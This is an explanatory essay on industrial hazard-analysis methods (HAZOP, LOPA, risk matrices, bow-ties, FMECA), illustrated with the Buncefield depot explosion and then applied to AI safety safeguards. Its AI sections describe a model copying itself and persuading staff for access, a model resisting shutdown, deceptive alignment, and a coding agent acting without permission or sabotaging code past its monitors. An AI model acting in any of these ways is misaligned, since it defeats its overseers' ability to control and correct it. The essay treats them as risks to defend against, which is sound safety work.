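# Risk assessment methods for prioritising AI safety mitigations

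## How engineers use scenarios to choose safeguards

Engineers in refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots use a family of methods called process hazard analysis to work out how an accident could happen and what to install against it. A team goes through possible accidents one at a time. For each, it notes the controls already in place, estimates how likely the accident still is and how bad it would be, and proposes further controls where the risk is too high. Engineers use the results to decide what to pay for next and how reliable it has to be. AI safety researchers have proposed using the same methods to choose safeguards for AI models, and that proposal is hard to judge without knowing how the methods work in industrial plants.

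In the United States, hazard analysis became a legal duty after a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released toxic gas in 1984 and killed thousands of people. American standards at the time dealt mostly with workers' routine exposure to chemicals. The workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, explained that these standards did not cover the precautions needed to prevent large accidental releases (OSHA, 1992). Its new rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to analyse each covered process with a recognised method. These methods include checklists, "what-if" questions, fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures) and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guide words such as "more" or "no" to each part of a design. At least one team member must know the process from experience, and a team must update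 the analysis at least every five years.

These methods are mostly qualitative. During the 1990s, the chemical industry added a simple calculation, called layer of protection analysis (LOPA), to judge whether the safeguards against a given accident are enough.

### The scenario worksheet

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a tank of petrol. To decide what to install, engineers also need a scenario, which is one chain of events from a first failure to a specified harm. In one scenario, the tank's level gauge sticks during a delivery, the tank overflows and the vapour explodes. The same tank has many other scenarios, and the team records each one in its own row of a worksheet.

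The first column holds the cause, or initiating event, with a frequency per year where the team can estimate one. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), published by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, groups the causes of a petrol tank overflow into equipment failures, human failures and external events, such as a distant refinery that keeps pumping after the depot has asked it to stop. In the guidance, engineers estimate the frequency of equipment failures from failure records. For human error, they multiply the number of times a year that someone does the task by the chance of a mistake each time. In an invented example, 100 deliveries a year and one mistake per 1,000 deliveries give 0.1 mistakes a year.

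Engineers then record the consequence, its severity and the existing safeguards. Some safeguards, such as alarms, prevent the unwanted event, while others limit the harm afterwards, such as a bund (a wall around a tank to contain spills). Engineers often draw both groups in a bow-tie diagram, with the event in the middle, causes and preventive barriers on the left, and mitigating barriers and consequences on the right.

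The risk rating usually describes the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the existing safeguards work as well as the team thinks they do. Some worksheets also include a rating for the inherent risk, which is the risk before counting any safeguards. A large gap between the two ratings means that safety in that scenario depends heavily on the safeguards working.

In the last column the team lists candidate measures, which are safeguards proposed but not installed. Many worksheets then give a second residual rating, with the measure assumed to be in place. The US rule requires the employer to resolve each recommendation, document its decision and schedule the work.

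Two rows for a petrol tank might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguards | Risk rating | Candidate measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge sticks during a delivery, 0.1 a year | Tank overflows; vapour may explode | Alarm on a separate switch; operator closes valve. Fails 1 time in 10 | Overflow 0.01 a year: too high | Automatic trip that shuts off the flow |
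| Delivery goes to the wrong tank, 0.02 a year | Same | Same | Overflow 0.002 a year: too high | Same |

### Reading a risk matrix

"Too high" needs a standard. The commonest one is a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. The team finds the row and the column for its scenario and reads off a verdict. HSE gives this grid for a tank overflow that leads to a fatal explosion:

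| Likelihood per year | 1 death | 2–10 deaths | 11–50 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Tolerable if ALARP | Tolerable if ALARP | Tolerable if ALARP |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Tolerable if ALARP | Tolerable if ALARP |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable | Tolerable if ALARP |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable | Broadly acceptable |

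ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". In ALARP cells, the operator may run the tank but must keep adding measures until no further measure is reasonably practicable.

Suppose a team puts its scenario at 1 in 200,000 a year with one death. The cell reads "broadly acceptable", and the team moves on. If the same explosion would kill five people, the verdict changes and the search for further measures continues. British depots went through a shift of this sort. Before 2005, as HSE recounts, an analyst would probably have expected an overflowing petrol tank to cause a limited fire and at worst a single death on the site. After the explosion at the Buncefield depot that year, the regulator told operators to assume a blast that could damage occupied buildings. The tanks had not changed, but their scenarios had moved to the right on the grid. (Critics also dispute whether such grids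 put scenarios in the right order at all.)

A team can replace the grid with a single number, a tolerable-risk target, which is the highest frequency it will accept for a particular harm. The harm has to be stated, because otherwise nobody can check a scenario against the target. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined studies submitted by British fuel companies and found one that applied a single target of one in a million to safety, environmental and financial risks, without specifying what the risk was of, or to whom.

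### Counting safeguards with LOPA

LOPA gives every safeguard a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when it is needed. A PFD of 0.1 means one failure in ten demands. The calculation is a multiplication:

scenario frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

The first row of the worksheet, still with invented numbers, covers the sticking gauge. The gauge sticks during a delivery 0.1 times a year, so without safeguards the tank would overflow about once a decade, which is the inherent risk. An alarm on a separate switch warns the operator, who closes the valve, and this arrangement has a PFD of 0.1. The residual frequency is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 overflows a year, which is 100 times the company's target of 0.0001.

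That factor also sets the reliability the missing safeguard needs, which is a PFD of 0.01 or better. An automatic trip with its own sensor and valve could provide it. The scenario would then meet the target, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001. British regulators and fuel companies took up LOPA largely because it lets engineers work out the required reliability before buying equipment.

A manager might prefer a second alarm, which costs far less. Under LOPA, the team gives it no credit, because the same operator has to answer both alarms and would miss both after leaving the room. Giving the second alarm a PFD of 0.1 as well would wrongly lower the estimated frequency to 0.001 a year.

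A safeguard counts if it meets three conditions. It must be able to stop the scenario by itself and in time. It must be independent of the initiating event and of every other safeguard in the calculation. Finally, it must be possible to test.

Independence causes the most trouble in practice. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) takes it to mean that a failure in one layer of protection cannot cause a failure in another. An alarm that takes its reading from the tank gauge gets no credit for reducing risk when the gauge has failed. Two layers that close the same valve both fail if the valve jams. The technical standard behind LOPA allows layers to share a part if that part fails much less often than the rest of each layer, though Chambers and Pearson warn that this is difficult to demonstrate. On a strict reading, even the first alarm in the example is of doubtful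 independence, because the British guidance treats the operator who watches the tank as part of the tank's normal control system, which has already failed.

Safeguards need regular testing because many fail without any sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the switch on the trip fails this way about once in 50 years. If technicians test it every year, a failure goes unnoticed for six months on average. The switch is therefore out of action for about half a year in every 50, which gives it a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. Without tests, the failure would go unnoticed until the trip was needed.

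The short formula covers one cause. HSE uses a longer version that adds up the frequencies from all the causes of the same harm. It also multiplies each frequency by factors for enabling conditions, which must be present for the failure to matter, and for conditional modifiers, such as the chance that the air is still enough for a vapour cloud to form or that something ignites it. For the invented tank, the misrouted delivery in the second row of the worksheet adds 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00002 overflows a year, and the total of 0.00012 now misses the target. Testing the trip every six months would halve its PFD and bring the total down to 0.00006. If one overflow in ten then led to an explosion, there would be 0.000006 explosions a year, or about 1 in 170,000. At that frequency, an explosion that kills five people still falls in the "tolerable if ALARP" band of the British grid, so the operator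 has to ask what else is practicable even though the tank meets the company's target.

This method is only as reliable as its estimates of the probability of failure on demand (PFD), and the least reliable estimates are those for human error. Chambers and Pearson report that some depots claimed an operator error rate of 1 in 1,000, which HSE's human-factors specialists consider very low and in need of strong evidence. One engineer told the reviewers that he did not know where his company's error rates came from, only that it had always used them.

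### The Buncefield overflow

The example is based on the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, on 11 December 2005. The fullest short account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the regulators responsible for major-accident sites in England and Wales. Petrol had been flowing by pipeline into Tank 912 since the previous evening. At 03:05 the tank's gauge stuck, and the level on the control-room screen stopped rising while the tank kept filling. Three alarms relied on that gauge, so none could sound. A separate switch higher up the tank was meant to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did neither.

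By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. A vapour cloud spread through the windless air until it was about 360 metres across. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. Over 40 people were injured, none died, and the fire burned for five days. Courts later convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

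Tank 912 would have looked well protected on a worksheet, with five safeguards: three gauge alarms, a final alarm and an automatic shutdown. Using an illustrative probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 for each, a careless team would multiply the frequency of a stuck gauge by 0.00001. But the counting rules give no credit for the three gauge alarms when the gauge is stuck. The final alarm and the shutdown count as one safeguard because both relied on the same switch, as Brazier (2025) points out in *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control*. The team should therefore multiply the frequency by only 0.1, which gives a risk 10,000 times higher than the careless estimate.

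Even the single credit overstated the tank's protection. The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in the level position after each test, because its lowest position disabled the switch. The manufacturer never made this clear to the installers, who took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off. Testing should have kept the switch's probability of failure on demand (PFD) low, but technicians left the switch unable to work after testing it, so its PFD was close to 1.

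The invented initiating frequency of 0.1 a year was also too low. It is close to the best figure HSE accepts for an ordinary control loop, which is one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or roughly 0.09 a year. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times in the 102 days before the explosion, a rate of about 50 a year, so a LOPA with textbook values would have greatly underestimated how often it failed. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge themselves and did not always log the fault, and the COMAH Competent Authority found that the operations manager did not know how often it stuck.

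UKOPA (2008), the association of British onshore pipeline operators, records that the investigators of the explosion recommended an automatic overfill protection system physically and electrically separate from the gauge. Industry and regulators chose LOPA as the common way to decide how reliable that system should be. Chambers and colleagues found unsuitable or very uncertain data in most of the early LOPA studies they assessed. Most of the consultants who wrote those studies still recommended high-integrity overfill protection, so at least this decision did not depend on a precise estimate of the probability of failure on demand (PFD). The reviewers thought the recommendation was right given the problems with the studies.

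### Ranking risks and ranking measures

Prioritising involves two tasks, which can lead to very different priorities. Ranking scenarios by risk shows where the danger is greatest, while ranking measures by the risk they remove for their cost shows where additional spending would do the most good.

Suppose a depot has two scenarios that would do equal harm: a leak through a corroded tank floor at 0.02 a year, and the overflow from a stuck gauge at 0.01 a year. The floor leak ranks first. These are the measures on offer, with every number invented:

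| Candidate measure | Frequency before | Frequency after | Removed per year | Cost | Removed per £100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tank floor | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | £2,000,000 | 0.0005 |
| Automatic trip | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | £100,000 | 0.0099 |
| Second alarm, same operator | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | £10,000 | 0 |

The trip removes almost as much risk as the new floor for a twentieth of the price, although it acts on the lower-ranked scenario. The second alarm costs the least but does not reduce the risk. If the two accidents had differed in severity, the team would have had to weight each accident's frequency by its harm before comparing them.

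The US rule only loosely connects ranking risks with ranking safeguards. OSHA requires employers to decide which processes to analyse first, based on considerations such as the extent of the hazards, the number of workers affected and the operating history. Employers must then resolve the analysis's recommendations promptly and keep a written schedule, but the rule gives no formula for which to carry out first. LOPA doesn't provide one either. It shows whether a scenario meets its target and how reliable the missing safeguard must be, which is little help to a manager who has ten scenarios that miss their targets and money for only three automatic shutdowns.

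Ranking measures is also harder than ranking scenarios, because a measure's value depends on which other measures are already in place. In the invented tank example, a trip added after the alarm prevents 0.0099 overflows a year. Without the alarm, the same trip would cut the frequency from 0.1 to 0.001 a year, preventing ten times as many. A measure may also work on several rows, as the trip does for both the stuck gauge and the misrouted delivery, so a team that scores it one row at a time will undervalue it.

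Some measures create new risks. Brazier considers lowering the pressure in the pipelines that fed Buncefield by building extra pumping stations along the route. This would be an improvement only if the lower pressure removed more risk than the new stations added. Supplying the depot by road or rail instead would make a large spill much less likely, but transporting petrol that way has its own risks.

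## The case for using plant-safety worksheets on AI systems

A company that runs an AI agent has much the same problem as a depot manager who can afford automatic shutdowns for only three of ten tanks. It could filter users' requests, restrict what the model can access, monitor what the model does or pay people to check its work, but it cannot do all of these at once. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that one ordinary purpose of risk management is to rank such efforts so that resources go to the right ones. They add that the use of established hazard analysis on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems) remains "comparatively limited".

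The argument for using plant-safety worksheets more on AI systems is modest. To fill in a row, people have to say what goes wrong first, who gets hurt and what safeguards already exist. They have to describe a specific event, such as "the agent finds an old password and logs in to a customer's server", rather than write "the model might misbehave". They can do this without a theory of how the model works inside, just as a refinery team can decide which tank gets a new floor without a complete theory of corrosion.

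Ze Shen Chin's *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem* (2022) compares AI with oil and gas production, whose safety practice he knew slightly. Chin asks readers to assume that AI improves fairly slowly and that its goals never quite match what people want. Accidents then happen, some fatal, and they get worse as models become more capable, but humanity survives and can improve the next system. Process safety developed under similar conditions, with new rules after the accidents at Bhopal and Buncefield. Chin concedes that its tools may not apply if a single system improves itself too suddenly for anyone to correct course.

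Chin also suspects that the tools suit fairly predictable AI systems better than powerful agents, because engineers developed them for bounded problems. A tank holds a known amount of petrol, which limits the size of any explosion. With a powerful enough model, even a small error in its goals might end in human extinction, and nobody can be confident that the worst case written in the consequence column is the worst possible. He worries that the tools could distract people from the hard part of the problem, and he hoped that his post would at least be useful as "a productive mistake".

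### Which methods to borrow

Refineries use only a few of the available risk assessment methods. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed more than 100 for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They began with an international standard on risk assessment and added methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They then dropped methods that consider only risks to the business, neglect rare disasters or aim to keep people reliable at routine tasks, along with many designed for hardware. They chose ten of the remainder, preferring those that can handle interactions between events, combine many people's views and look ahead.

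| Method | What the company does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomies | Sorts known risks into categories and looks for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Delphi technique | Collects and combines expert forecasts | Strongly recommended |
| Risk matrices | Rates risks by likelihood and severity | Strongly recommended |
| Scenario analysis | Imagines several futures and looks for the risks in each | Recommended |
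| Fishbone method | Works back from a harm by repeatedly asking "why?" | Recommended |
| Causal mapping | Draws how causes and consequences affect one another | Recommended |
| Bow-tie analysis | Sets controls between causes, event and consequences | Recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how each event would change the odds of the others | Encouraged |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Looks for unsafe instructions and missing feedback between controllers and what they control | Encouraged |
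| Checklists | Puts standard questions to staff before routine decisions | Encouraged |

In their review, Koessler and Schuett urge AI companies to learn from other industries, but they do not recommend HAZOP or LOPA, the chemical industry's main worksheets. Nor do they recommend FMECA (failure modes, effects and criticality analysis), in which engineers list how each component can fail and score each failure. They group all three with the hardware methods, which they think may be too simple for catastrophes with many interacting causes. They would reconsider the hardware methods if, among other things, companies began to use one AI system to keep a dangerous one in check. A company that uses a second model to monitor its coding agent is doing something close to that.

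The three methods Koessler and Schuett recommend most strongly produce a taxonomy, a set of forecasts and a risk matrix. These would show a safety manager which risks look worst, but not which safeguard to choose. Bow-tie analysis and STPA deal with safeguards directly. Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with the bow-tie, because STPA takes much longer to learn and apply.

They claim only that companies should not skip the easy step of looking at what other industries do. The ten methods together would "not be sufficient" for catastrophic risks, they write, because companies also need to test their models for dangerous abilities and tendencies and to develop methods specifically for AI.

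### Finding the ways an AI system can go wrong

Koessler and Schuett also passed over the hazard identification study, or HazID, because a team needs some other technique to come up with the hazards. Chin starts from it. In his account the team takes seven steps:

1. List the hazards by category, with prompts such as "severe weather" or "terrorist activity".
2. Write down the possible causes of each.
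3. Write down the credible consequences.
4. Rank the hazards on a risk matrix.
5. List the mitigations already in place.
6. Recommend further ones.
7. Name someone to carry out each action.

Chin would have the team ask how developers built the model, what they do and do not know about it, what it can reach in the outside world, and how it could fail. The team ranks hazards at step 4 but doesn't list existing mitigations until step 5, so on a literal reading it ranks inherent risk, meaning the risk before mitigations. If the aim is to choose safeguards, the team has to return to the matrix after step 5 to see what a new measure would add.

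A worksheet prompt such as "severe weather" is of little use for a language model. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) supply better prompts in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems*. Their catalogue, which Chin helped to write, lists things that can go wrong with general-purpose models and measures against them, from the collection of training data to deception by agents and attacks on the company's computers. They designed the list of risk sources as a checklist, so that a team is less likely to overlook one. They label some measures as experimental because researchers know little about their drawbacks.

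A team could fill several worksheet columns from the catalogue, but not the likelihood column. Gipiškis and colleagues leave each company to work out which risks matter most in its own case, and they warn that the catalogue is incomplete. They think the hardest step with these models is combining technical judgement with a moral judgement about what society will accept. Developers of a new kind of model have no published grid of tolerable frequencies like the one a depot engineer can consult for fatal explosions.

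A HAZOP goes further than a checklist because the team applies each guide word to a part of its own system. Applying "more" to "pressure", for example, leads the team to consider a burst vessel. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) applies the same method to a self-driving factory vehicle. Chambers, of HSE's Science Division, was also first author on the 2009 review of LOPA studies at fuel depots. The vehicle is a small flatbed that carries raw materials and finished parts between machines, and people, pallets and other vehicles get in its way. It navigates with cameras and LiDAR (laser distance sensing) rather than guide wires or magnetic tape, and an AI system that nobody can inspect in detail makes every steering and speed decision.

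Chambers argues that the old guide words miss failures peculiar to AI, and he adds new ones, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". This is one row of his worksheet:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part of the system | Navigation |
| Parameter | Sensor input |
| Guide word | Misinterpretation |
| Deviation | Vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space |
| Causes | Glare; sensors drift out of calibration |
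| Consequences | Vehicle hits a structure or a person; production line stops |
| Existing safeguards | Operator's remote override; emergency stop buttons |
| Candidate measures | Check sensor data in real time; test in all likely environments |

In the glare scenario, the vehicle drives into somebody even though its cameras work and its software runs as its developers wrote it. A list of broken components would not include this scenario, which is the best argument for the new guide words. Chambers uses them to find other scenarios. The vehicle overestimates its clearance and attempts a risky manoeuvre ("overconfidence"), performs worse as the factory changes ("drift"), is bad at detecting dark objects ("bias amplification"), or meets an arrangement of obstacles unlike any in its training ("generalisation failure").

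His candidate measures vary more in how ready they are to implement. A team could start adding unusual cases to the training data at once. Developing algorithms that detect drift in real time sounds more like a research project, and an engineer would need a way to test them before giving them credit in a LOPA.

Chambers applies his guide words to the finished vehicle. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) also applies guide words to the way the AI was made. Its method, HILLS, runs a separate HAZOP at each of three levels: the whole system, the development of the machine-learning model, and the inside of the model. The paper tries the method on an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find its dock. An object detector locates the dock in camera images so that the vehicle can plan its path.

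The traditional guide words still work at the level of the whole vehicle. For example, combining "no" with "action" identifies a failure in which the vehicle does nothing while the current pushes it off course. One cause is a camera that sends no data, and one remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound.

To analyse the model's development, Qi and colleagues change the meaning of some old words, so that "less" refers to too little data instead of too little liquid. They also add new words, such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", the last for data that an attacker has altered. Applying "wrong" to labelling gives a row in which people mislabel the training pictures and the detector becomes inaccurate. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard because the mislabelled pictures cannot cause a collision until the model is used in a vehicle. The remedy is to check the labels long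 before launch. An analysis that began with the finished vehicle could list "misclassification" as a cause but would have no row for why the detector misclassifies things.

Inside the model, the team treats blocks of layers as parts of the system and looks for causes of failure, such as unsuitable settings. This level of the analysis would be the hardest to transfer to a language model. Engineers know what the feature-extracting block of an object detector is for, so they know what would count as a failure, but nobody can describe the job of each layer in a large language model in the same way.

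Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective and that two experts may use different words for the same cause. HILLS connects its levels partly by matching words, so different choices can hide a link. For example, "no localisation" in the model might explain "no action" by the vehicle, but the match appears only if both teams wrote "no". To attach numbers to the links, Qi and colleagues sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives the probability of each event depending on its causes. Experts have to supply those probabilities, and the ones in the paper are illustrative. The more abstract items are also hard to express as variables. Qi and colleagues describe applying such a network in practice as an open challenge. The published case also covers only how the vehicle perceives its surroundings, not how it plans its movements.

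### Mapping the barriers

Once a team has its scenarios, a bow-tie diagram can show where safeguards are lacking. Koessler and Schuett sketch one for a model that copies itself during or just after training. The left side shows the causes: the model has access to the training software or to spare hardware, or persuades a person to provide it. The preventive barriers include isolating the computers from outside networks and requiring several people to approve access. The right side shows the consequences, such as copies that survive when the company switches off the original, or uncertainty about whether staff have found every copy. Automated searches for copies and a rehearsed incident plan would limit the harm.

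A company could draw this diagram in an afternoon and might notice, for example, that it has four barriers on the left and none on the right. But the diagram puts causes and barriers on separate straight lines, so it leaves out interactions between them. This omission matters more for AI than for petrol. A model's skill at persuasion, for instance, is a cause on one line but also threatens every barrier that relies on a person's approval. Koessler and Schuett also warn that some of these diagrams need strong protection, because they would show an attacker where the barriers are.

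Chin also used a bow-tie in 2022 to map controls on the deployment of a harmful AI system, and he noted how most of the barriers could fail. For example, an off switch works only if the model does not resist being switched off, and researchers do not know how to guarantee that. Chin could not give failure probabilities, but his description of how the barriers could fail is still more informative than a plain list of safeguards.

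### Scoring the failures

In an FMECA, the team gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10. One is for severity, one for how often the failure occurs and one for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying them gives the risk priority number, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. Chambers scores four failures of the factory vehicle:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection difficulty | Risk priority number |
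|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system misreads its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Contaminated data gets into the training set | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Route planner fails to settle on an action | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Attacker feeds the sensors false input | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

Unusual lighting or an odd posture can cause the first failure, in which the vehicle may not see a person in its path. The existing controls are a human who keeps watch and some basic visual alarms, so it is easy to accept that this failure belongs at the top. The bottom of the table is more surprising. The attack has the highest severity of the four but ranks below a planning fault whose listed effects are poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys. (Critics of risk priority numbers dispute whether multiplying such scores makes sense in the first place.)

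Chambers gives no data to support his scores. For the misreading failure, he recommends a system to detect anomalies in the sensor data, but he does not estimate what the score of 315 would be with that system in place. Without a second score, readers can use the table to rank failures but not safeguards.

Scores become harder to use when the harm has no upper limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes an FMECA entry for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The failure is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals, and the cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the human reviewers. Severity is catastrophic and occurrence is "low but non-zero", so criticality is extreme, and the paper concludes that the failure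 justifies significant investment. That may be right, but every catastrophic failure with a non-zero probability would lead to the same conclusion, so it would not help a company decide which of several such failures to address first.

Ordinary failures of AI agents are easier to score, because researchers have seen more of them. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) contains a risk register for an AI agent that does research. It scores each failure out of 5 for impact and likelihood, and gives a reason for each score. Making things up gets 4 for impact, because accuracy is central to the agent's job, and 5 for likelihood, because several studies have found that language models do it often. A leak of personal data gets 3 for likelihood, because researchers have demonstrated attacks that cause such leaks on language models but not on agents that search the web. Another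 failure gets 2 for likelihood, because it is possible in theory but nobody has demonstrated it yet.

The written reasons let readers challenge the scores, which is harder to do with Chambers's numbers. They also show that the likelihood scores were assigned on different grounds. The scores for made-up content and leaks of personal data follow the published research, while one failure scores 4 because it is relatively easy to carry out, although academic papers have not systematically demonstrated it. Scores that follow the research may be too low for common failures that nobody has looked for. Buncefield had the same problem with gauge faults that were not logged.

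When frequencies are missing, Koessler and Schuett suggest replacing likelihood in the risk matrix with vulnerability. The team then rates its exposure as high, medium or low, mainly by checking whether its controls exist and work. Vulnerability is easier to judge than likelihood for something that has never happened. However, a badly guarded scenario gets the same rating whether the threat arises every day or once in a thousand years.

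### Counting the vehicle's safeguards

Chambers also puts the factory vehicle through a LOPA. The initiating event is a navigation error due to concept drift, which means that conditions in the factory have moved away from those the AI learned from. He puts this at 0.1 a year, with a target of 0.00001 collisions a year, and multiplies in the usual way by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD):

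| Safeguard | PFD | Collisions per year so far | Chambers's note on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.1 | – |
| Anomaly detector puts the vehicle into a safe state | 0.1 | 0.01 | May fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data |
| Operator takes over remotely | 0.1 | 0.001 | Operator may be tired or slow |
| Separate LiDAR system avoids collisions | 0.01 | 0.00001 | Different sensor and algorithm make a shared failure less likely |
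| Operator presses a hard-wired emergency stop | 0.1 | 0.000001 | Hardware, independent of the AI software |

The result is one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target. The running total also shows that the vehicle already meets its target with the LiDAR system, so the emergency stop only adds a margin, which would not be visible in a matrix. If the company wanted to save money, it would look at the emergency stop, provided that it trusted the other PFDs.

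Chambers concludes that nobody can assume that protection layers are independent when AI is involved, because a failure can spread from one piece of software to another. Yet he gives the anomaly detector full credit, even though he notes that it may fail together with the AI it is supposed to check. The operator also appears twice, and a strict reviewer would ask whether the same person has to notice the danger both times, as with the second alarm on the petrol tank. Chambers's fault tree for the same vehicle includes poor training data in two places.

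Protection relies less on AI in a second scenario, in which a person walks into the vehicle's path. Conventional safety laser scanners get a PFD of 0.01 and a physical fence gets 0.1. With the anomaly detector at 0.1 and the LiDAR system at 0.01, the estimated frequency falls from 0.1 to 0.0000001 a year, below the target of 0.000001. Both conventional safeguards would keep working however badly the AI performed. The vehicle example therefore supports the claim that the counting method works best on an AI system when much of the protection comes from conventional equipment.

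Chambers presents all these worksheets as conceptual. He left out hardware faults and reports no trial on a working vehicle. HSE paid for the work, but the slides carry a disclaimer that they do not necessarily reflect HSE policy and do not change existing guidance. He claims the adapted methods are a first step and could help companies satisfy regulators about simple AI systems. His study is good evidence that engineers can fill in the worksheets for such a system, but it has no data on whether a factory that did so would have fewer collisions.

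Chin is also unsure how long a completed worksheet stays accurate. Drift keeps changing the vehicle's risks, and he thinks reviews won't catch every change, whether they are periodic or triggered by something like an incident. An update every five years, the minimum for American chemical plants, would be too slow for an AI company that replaces the model behind its product several times in a year, because each new model can alter any PFD that depends on the model's behaviour. Chin would also borrow management of change, an engineering routine in which people from several disciplines review a plant modification for new hazards before anyone makes it. For an AI model, they would ask how more parameters or training data might change its behaviour.

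### A worksheet for a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs software on a company's computers. It is less predictable than a factory vehicle, but its job, permissions and users are known, which makes it a fair test of the method. All the numbers in the example below are invented. Severity is measured in points so that the company can compare different harms. Residual risk is frequency × PFD × severity, in points per year.

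| Scenario | Attempts per year | Existing safeguard | PFD | Severity | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts on outside systems without permission | 10 | Limited access rights | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent gives a user harmful assistance | 100 | Training to refuse | 0.01 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent sabotages code and nobody detects it | 1 | Automated tests | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |

Harmful requests are by far the most frequent problem, but the agent refuses 99 in 100 and each one that succeeds does limited damage. Sabotage comes up once a year but accounts for most of the total of 33, because the tests miss half of it and the damage is severe.

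The company is considering four measures. A network allow-list lets the agent contact only approved addresses and removes 90% of the risk from acting on outside systems. A second model that monitors the agent halves both that risk and the risk of sabotage. Human code review removes 70% of the sabotage risk. A better refusal classifier, a program that screens requests and answers, removes 80% of the risk from harmful assistance. One unit of cost is £100,000 a year.

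| Candidate measure | Risk removed | Cost | Removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring model | 5 + 10 = 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Network allow-list | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Refusal classifier | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Human code review | 14 | 7 | 2 |

The monitor ranks first largely because it removes points from two rows. If the team had scored it only against outside actions, it would have removed 5 points for 3 units of cost, a ratio of about 1.7, and ranked last.

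Continuing down this table would be a mistake because the measures overlap. The four entries under "risk removed" add up to 40.4 points, which is more than the 33 points of risk that exist. Once the company installs the monitor, the risk from outside actions is 5 and the risk from sabotage is 10. The allow-list can then remove only 4.5 points and code review only 7, while the classifier acts on a scenario that the monitor does not affect.

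| Candidate measure | Removed per unit of cost, before the monitor | After the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal classifier | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Network allow-list | 3 | 1.5 |
| Human code review | 2 | 1 |

The classifier now ranks above the allow-list, so the team has to recompute the order after every purchase. The sums also depend on the assumption that the monitor catches half of what the other safeguards miss, which would be wrong if it tends to miss the same cases. If the company buys all four measures, it spends 14 units and the remaining risk is 4.1.

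Even a recomputed order can waste money when the budget is fixed. Suppose the company has 10 units. Buying the best measure at each step gives it the monitor, the classifier and the allow-list, which cost 7 and remove 21.9 points, leaving 3 units, which is too little for code review. The allow-list and code review together cost 10 and remove 23 points, so the best purchase leaves out the measure that ranked first. A team with four candidates can check all 16 combinations by hand. With 40 candidates there are about a trillion, so the team would need a computer program or have to settle for the step-by-step order.

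Chin describes a rougher way to order measures, the hierarchy of controls, which needs no numbers. Engineers first try to remove a hazard. If they can't, their next options, in order of preference, are to replace it with something safer, change the design, rely on rules and procedures, and use protective equipment. For the coding agent, cutting off the internet would remove most of one hazard, the allow-list is a design change, and human code review is a procedure. The hierarchy therefore puts the allow-list before code review, as the worksheet does. It doesn't rank the allow-list against the monitor, because both are design changes.

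The least certain number in the worksheet is the one attempt at sabotage a year, because a company that misses half of the sabotage cannot count it. At one attempt every ten years, the sabotage risk falls from 20 to 2. The monitor then removes 6 points, or 2 per unit of cost, and ranks below both the allow-list and the classifier. The break-even point is 0.4 attempts a year, or about two in five years. The monitor ranks first whether the true rate is one a year or three, so the team only has to decide whether the rate is above the break-even point. It can look for evidence on that before it spends anything.

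## The case for ranking safeguards by modelled probabilities

The coding-agent company's worksheet allows only one estimate of how often the agent attempts sabotage. With a probability model, the company can enter a range instead and calculate how often each safeguard would rank first across that range.

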